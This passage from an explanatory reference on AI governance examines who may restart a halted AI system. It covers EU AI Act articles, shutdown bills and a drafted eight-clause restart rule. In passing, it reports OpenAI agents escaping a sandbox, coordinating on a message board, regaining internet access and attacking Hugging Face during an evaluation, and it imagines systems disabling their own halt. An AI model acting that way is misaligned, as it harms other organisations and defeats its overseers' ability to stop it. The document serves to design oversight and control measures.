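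Competition also makes waiting harder. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but "neither is stopping". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace across companies and countries, and Anthropic wants a mechanism that others can verify. So neither company seems to think its own restraint is enough.

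Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has judged well. In September OpenAI repeated its commitment to slow or stop work on systems "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", which makes the company the judge of its own safeguards. Casar complained that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurances while it withheld the logs. He also asked whether it would hold off on comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished its review. By then Anthropic had resumed its evaluations while the review was still being planned, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

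The July restart at OpenAI is a stronger objection, because it went wrong without anyone having to put money before safety. The developer knew more than any outsider, but the people who handled the incident did not know what another team had seen in May. An outside reviewer who read only the incident file would have missed it too. To find it, the reviewer would have needed the right to question staff who had worked with the agents, and enough time to do so before the evaluations resumed.

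## What AI law says about resumption, and how a restart rule could read

No AI law required OpenAI to get outside permission before resuming its evaluations in July 2026. Lawmakers in Europe, Asia and the United States have written provisions for stopping AI systems, but they mostly haven't specified who may restart a stopped system, or on what evidence. The European Union's AI Act goes into the most detail.

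### A halted system under the AI Act

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and an employee notices that it is rejecting nearly everyone from one district. Credit assessment counts as high-risk under the Act. The bank is the deployer and the company that supplies the system is the provider, and both have duties to stop the system.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to give the person overseeing the system a stop button or a similar procedure, so that the system can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, and the article has no equivalent of the latch or the reset. A system that came back by itself after a reboot could arguably comply. (A robot with the same AI inside would also have to satisfy machinery law, which forbids this.)

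Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national authority. "Suspend" implies that the bank may use the system again, but the article doesn't specify when. The duty presumably ends when the bank no longer has reason to see a risk, which leaves that judgment to the bank. The bank isn't well placed to make it, because deployers can't inspect a model and have to rely on the provider's account of it, as Perez notes. If the provider says a new release has fixed the fault, the bank could test the release on past applications, but the article doesn't require it to.

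Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Presumably the provider may re-enable a disabled system once it conforms. If the repair is a substantial modification, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, which is the closest the Act comes to an inspection before a restart. For most stand-alone systems, including those for credit, the provider does this assessment itself.

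Some faults are also serious incidents, which the provider must report and investigate. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 73* bars the provider from altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it has first informed the authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft guidance in the same terms. The provider doesn't have to wait for an answer, so it could inform the authorities on Monday and restart a retrained model on Wednesday. Protecting the evidence is easy with software, because the provider can keep an exact copy of the faulty version and repair another.

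National authorities can impose a halt too. The European Commission's *Article 79* summarises the procedure. The authority evaluates a risky system and, if it breaches the Act, requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't act, the authority provisionally restricts or prohibits the system. Article 80 extends the procedure to systems that a provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk, and Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, so these powers could apply to the bank's system.

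None of these articles sets out how an operator gets a measure lifted after a repair. Under Article 81, if another country's authority or the Commission objects to a provisional measure, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. If it was not, the country that imposed it must withdraw it. This corrects a mistaken halt but doesn't help a provider whose system was faulty and now works.

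| Article | What it requires | Who may end the halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14(4)(e) | The provider builds in a way to stop the system safely | Not stated |
| 20 | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system | Not stated, presumably the provider |
| 26(5) | The deployer suspends its use of the system | Not stated, presumably the deployer |
| 73(6) | The provider informs authorities before it alters evidence of the cause | Not stated |
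| 79 and 80 | The authority orders corrections and may restrict the system | Not stated for a repaired system |
| 81 | The Commission reviews disputed national measures | The country that took the measure, if the Commission finds it unjustified |
| 82 | The authority orders measures against a compliant but risky system | Not stated for a repaired system |

The bank and its provider don't have to meet the first three of these duties yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 14, 20 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for credit, employment and education, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts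 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Articles 73 and 79 to 82 have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 73 probably has little effect so far, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them start to apply in December 2027. Authorities can already use the Article 79 procedure in some cases. A recital reproduced by the law site Springlex extends it to prohibited systems and to risky systems that break the transparency rules.

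For general-purpose models, which companies adapt to many tasks, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it sets no conditions for the model's return. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to withhold or withdraw a model, as necessary, if they can't determine that its risks are acceptable. The signatory decides whether they are, so it can presumably bring the model back on its own authority.

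### Shutdown provisions elsewhere

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would carry out a shutdown and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown clauses that Perez cites have no counterpart for restarting.

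U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill two House members introduced in July, has a fuller procedure. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents. These include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and interference with a lawful shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers it consists of) and its operating data, notify users and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then verify compliance by an audit, inspection or similar means.

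An order under the bill has no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the system stays off in the meantime, and if the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. These routes suit a company that thinks the order was wrong. A company that accepts the order and spends two weeks on a repair will have missed the first deadline, and the court would presumably review the order rather than the repair. That company would depend on the Secretary's willingness to lift the order, much as Anthropic depended on the Commerce Department.

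The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which its supporters cited, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

A South Korean law in force lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The law doesn't specify how long the shutdown lasts or who may end it. Because several agencies can make the request, a company might not know whether the agency that stopped its service can also allow it to resume. Under a newer Korean law, the science minister may order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties. Correcting the violation would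 presumably satisfy the order, although the law has no procedure for confirming the correction.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Its 2026 rules for chatbots that imitate people require the provider to limit or stop the service on discovering a major security threat, and to store the relevant records. These records would help whoever decides on a restart, but neither set of rules specifies who that is. Vietnam's authorities may require the suspension, recall or "reassessment" of a system after a serious incident. A reassessment would be a sensible condition for ending a suspension, but the law lists it only as an alternative to suspension.

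The text closest to the machine rule is the PAUSE Act, another California bill that didn't become law. If a user of a companion chatbot showed a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the bill would have blocked the chatbot's replies until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. The bill therefore had a latch and specified who could release it. The latch would have applied to one conversation at a time, and the moderator would have worked for the company.

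### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, leaving out those that only regulate an older activity, such as driving, or only prohibit a particular output. He looked for three kinds of binding provision: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the ability to stop. Seven instruments had at least one: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a California law on labelling AI-generated content. None of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume, and Perez found no provision on who may authorise a return to service or what evidence that requires.

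Seven out of forty makes stop provisions look a little scarcer than they are. The forty include about a dozen technical standards, company policies and voluntary principles, which few people would expect to contain a binding duty. They also include 13 similar chatbot statutes from 12 American states, which Perez counts separately. Without the standards, policies and principles, and with the chatbot statutes counted as one, the figure is seven out of 16.

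Perez found no procedure for resumption, however one counts. This finding rests on less systematic work than his findings on stopping, because he organised the survey around what the law allows people to stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping and whose knowledge counts. His tables have no column for restarts. Readers can check the finding against his supplement, which reproduces the halting provisions of all seven instruments. None of these provisions sets out a procedure for starting again. The supplement leaves out related articles, such as the EU's Article 81, so it can't show whether a partial answer exists elsewhere in the same laws.

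Perez also studied 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, which two language models classified under his instructions. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system, so a restart rule could have mattered in at most the other 241. Stops were more common for agentic systems (32%) than for non-agentic tools (18%), although the two models' classifications of how autonomous a system was often differed.

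His main proposal is a power to order the companies that host a system, such as those that run its servers or carry an agent's requests to its tools, to halt it. Each order would include reasons, and affected parties could get a prompt review. The order would also set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. This would have removed much of the uncertainty about Fable 5, since Anthropic's customers could have read the conditions on the day of the halt.

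He would also have each order expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. Expiry protects companies from orders that last "until further notice" because nobody reviews them. But it also means the halt ends on a timer, as in a software circuit breaker, so an agency could release a dangerous system by missing a deadline. If expiry ended only the government's hold, a missed deadline would not restart the system by itself, because the company would still need to inspect the system, reset its own halt and give a start command.

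Perez wants the firms involved to agree on an interruption plan before a system goes into use, because they often control different parts of it. The same plan should cover restarting the system. Suppose one firm runs the agent's program and another runs the model. If the program is still sending requests when the model is switched back on, the agent resumes immediately, even if the firm running the program hasn't finished checking it.

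### A draft restart rule

The eight clauses below are this reference's own synthesis, and no legislature or standards body has adopted them. They apply after a person, a monitor or an authority halts an AI system, not after an ordinary crash. The draft text of each clause is in italics, followed by the rule or case it is based on.

1. *A halt stays in force until a person resets it. Time, a reboot or the return of a connection does not end it.* The first part is the latch in ISO 13850. The second comes from the EU machinery rules on power and network failures.
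2. *Before anyone repairs or restarts the system, the operator saves the logs, the model version and the system's state where the system cannot change them.* After Salem, American utilities had to describe how they preserve physical evidence of a shutdown. Article 73(6) and the AI Kill Switch Act protect evidence from AI systems.
3. *Only a person whom the operator has named in advance may reset the halt, after a recorded inspection and with credentials the system cannot reach. If an authority ordered the halt, its order must state what the operator has to show and who will judge it.* ISO requires a deliberate human reset and puts the reset button for automatic stops outside the danger zone. Italy's data protection authority published its conditions for ChatGPT within two weeks.
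4. *The reset starts nothing. The system runs only after a person gives a separate start command that names the version and the saved state to load.* This is the rule in points 1.2.3 and 1.2.4.3 of the machinery laws. Fable 5 likewise stayed off after the Commerce Department withdrew its controls, until Anthropic switched it on.
5. *Start commands, queued tasks and schedules from before the reset have no effect until a person reissues them.* A machine must discard any start command that arrives during an emergency stop, and Nasdaq's kill switch cancels a firm's old orders.
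6. *After a serious or grave halt, the system returns in stages, and a person approves each widening after examining the results so far.* Machinery law requires a deliberate act for a significant change in operating conditions. Mythos 5 came back by groups of users.
7. *A serious halt needs a second approval from someone who does not answer for the system's output or earn more when it runs. A grave halt also needs the approval of an outside body, which must give reasons by a fixed deadline.* The NRC's guidelines keep a reactor shut down until a committee has met if either reviewer objects, and the NRC itself decides after a reactor has exceeded a safety limit.
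8. *The operator records who halted and reset the system and on what evidence. After a grave halt it publishes the record, without details that would help an attacker.* The Federal Aviation Administration published its order and its list of repairs for the 737 MAX. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its October restart only weeks afterwards.

Clause 7 departs most from the machine rule, under which one person is enough. A press can hurt only people near it, and one worker can see whether anyone is there, but an agent can harm people in other companies who don't know it exists. The draft therefore gives someone a reason to look after those people's interests.

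### Grading a halt by its severity

If every restart needed an outside body's approval, engineers would hesitate to halt a system, as the costs of restarting in the earlier example suggest. The draft rule therefore has three grades.

| | Minor | Serious | Grave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | Small, reversible harm inside the operator's own systems, with a known cause | Customers or outsiders lost money or data, the system got around a restriction, or nobody can find the cause | Someone died or was badly hurt, or the system broke into another organisation's computers or disabled its own halt |
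| Who must approve the reset | One named person | The named person and an independent colleague | The same two people and an outside body |
| How the system returns | All at once, if the named person agrees | In stages | In stages, with the outside body approving the first |
| Record | Kept by the operator | Kept by the operator and open to inspectors | Published |

If an agent is halted for filing 40 invoices in the wrong folder, the halt is minor, and one engineer could restart it in ten minutes. The case of OpenAI's long-running model, which left its sandbox, would count as serious, and the attack on Hugging Face was grave.

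Operators will be tempted to call a grave halt serious and a serious one minor. Perez similarly criticizes existing law for often letting a company decide whether it has crossed the threshold for stopping. The grades should therefore depend on facts that others can check, such as a death or an intrusion. Whoever ordered the halt would set the first grade, and anyone involved could raise it. Only the independent colleague could lower a serious grade, and only the outside body could lower a grave one. Operators could still hide an incident, though California and Connecticut now forbid large AI developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

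The July restart at OpenAI is a fair test of the draft. The halt would have counted as serious under it, because the agents had got around a restriction. The second approver might have learned of the agents' message board from the team that had seen it, or might not have asked the right people. A staged return would have helped only if the first stage had lasted about two days, the time the agents needed to get back onto the internet. A one-day trial would have looked like a success unless somebody had noticed the agents' failed attempts.

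### People who depend on the service

A stopped press usually harms nobody, and the machine rule relies on this, but a halted AI service may leave patients or customers without something they need. TechRepublic raises this problem for businesses that build on a model the government could shut down overnight.

Suppose a hospital halts a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each week without it the staff treat one more patient too late. After a repair, there is a 10% chance that the program still has its fault, which would delay treatment for five patients a week. Restarting would delay treatment for an average of 0.5 patients a week, compared with one if the hospital waits. The hospital should restart, even though it can't be sure it has found the cause.

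The draft allows for this because it doesn't require certainty about the cause, and the people who approve the reset can weigh the harm of staying off. They could have nurses check every warning in the first stage, or return the program to only one ward. The named person and the second approver would still have to make and record that decision, so a worried manager couldn't simply switch the program back on.

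It is better to have a fallback ready than to face the choice under pressure. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients or authorise payments. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would consider requiring companies to be able to move such operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is cheap to keep ready, but it may have the same fault, so someone should test it for that fault before relying on it.

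### Approvals that become routine

A person who approves 200 restarts a year, nearly all of them harmless, will probably stop reading the evidence, and their signature will then delay restarts without making them safer.

The grades reduce the number of approvals that need a second person, which should leave more time for each. The form can also include questions that take thought, such as which piece of evidence mattered most and what would have led the approver to refuse. Approvers can still copy last month's answers, but an inspector who reads twenty forms in a row will notice.

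Operators can also test how carefully approvers review restart requests by planting flawed ones. A safety team could add ten a year, each with a deliberate flaw such as a log with a missing hour, and tell the approver only afterwards. The review is probably working if the approver refuses nine of them, and it isn't if the approver refuses only two. A record of approving every real request is less informative, because those requests may all have been sound. The planted requests must never be able to start a real system, and ten a year give only a rough estimate.

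Some approvals will still be routine. The separate start command and the staged return matter partly because they limit the damage when somebody signs without reading.

### Copies that no latch can hold

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own computers. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can halt its own service but not the thousands of copies running elsewhere. Thieves who copied a closed model could also keep running it. SB 1047 reflected this limit by covering only the derivatives under the developer's control.

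The draft rule binds whoever operates a system, so each company that runs a copy would have to keep its own halt in force. This helps with businesses that intend to obey the law, but not with criminals. Someone must also tell all the operators about the fault, and the publisher may not know who they are.

Governments could also regulate the hardware. Perez notes that no law in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that a system runs on, and his emergency orders would apply to some of the companies that control them. He also describes proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their authorisation. Such a processor would fail safe, because it would switch off if someone forgot to renew it. But the method wouldn't work on processors that people already own, and a mistake by the renewing office could shut down processors used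 by hospitals as well as those used by criminals.

Without such a law, authorities have to rely on goodwill. Perez gives the example of the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group couldn't force any of them to act because they would quit.

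So the objection is correct for published weights. Because publication can't be reversed, the kind of evidence the draft requires for a restart is needed beforehand instead. The objection is weaker for models a company keeps on its own servers. For example, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on the day it received the order.

### Regulators who can't judge the evidence

An outside body that doesn't understand the system may approve whatever the company submits, or refuse everything to be safe. Regulators are only beginning to build the ability to evaluate AI models. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they will report to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Perez points out that neither statute ensures that either office has the expertise or the authority to intervene.

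Under the draft, the company presents the evidence and the outside body looks for weaknesses in it, so the body doesn't have to repeat the company's engineering. Small checks can reveal a lot, as the NRC found when it read a handful of exam papers from Salem. An official could similarly pick three of the agent's actions at random and ask for the bank's or the mail server's record of each.

The body can bring in experts for harder questions. The AI Act has a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a risky general-purpose model but can't compel a company to give it access. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five independent organisations to assess AI models. Dario Amodei has proposed evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. They would be well placed to judge a restart because they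 would already know the system and could talk to several teams. But that arrangement is voluntary, and an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation may be reluctant to keep that company's most profitable model switched off. Perez leaves open how the public should oversee such evaluators.

An expert body can still be wrong, so the draft requires reasons and a deadline to help the company contest a refusal. If the deadline passes without a decision, the system should stay off, but the company should be able to go to court at once. The AI Kill Switch Act treats silence from the Secretary as a refusal and then allows an appeal. The same approach would suit a request to restart, provided the company could make it after finishing the repair and not only in the first 48 hours.
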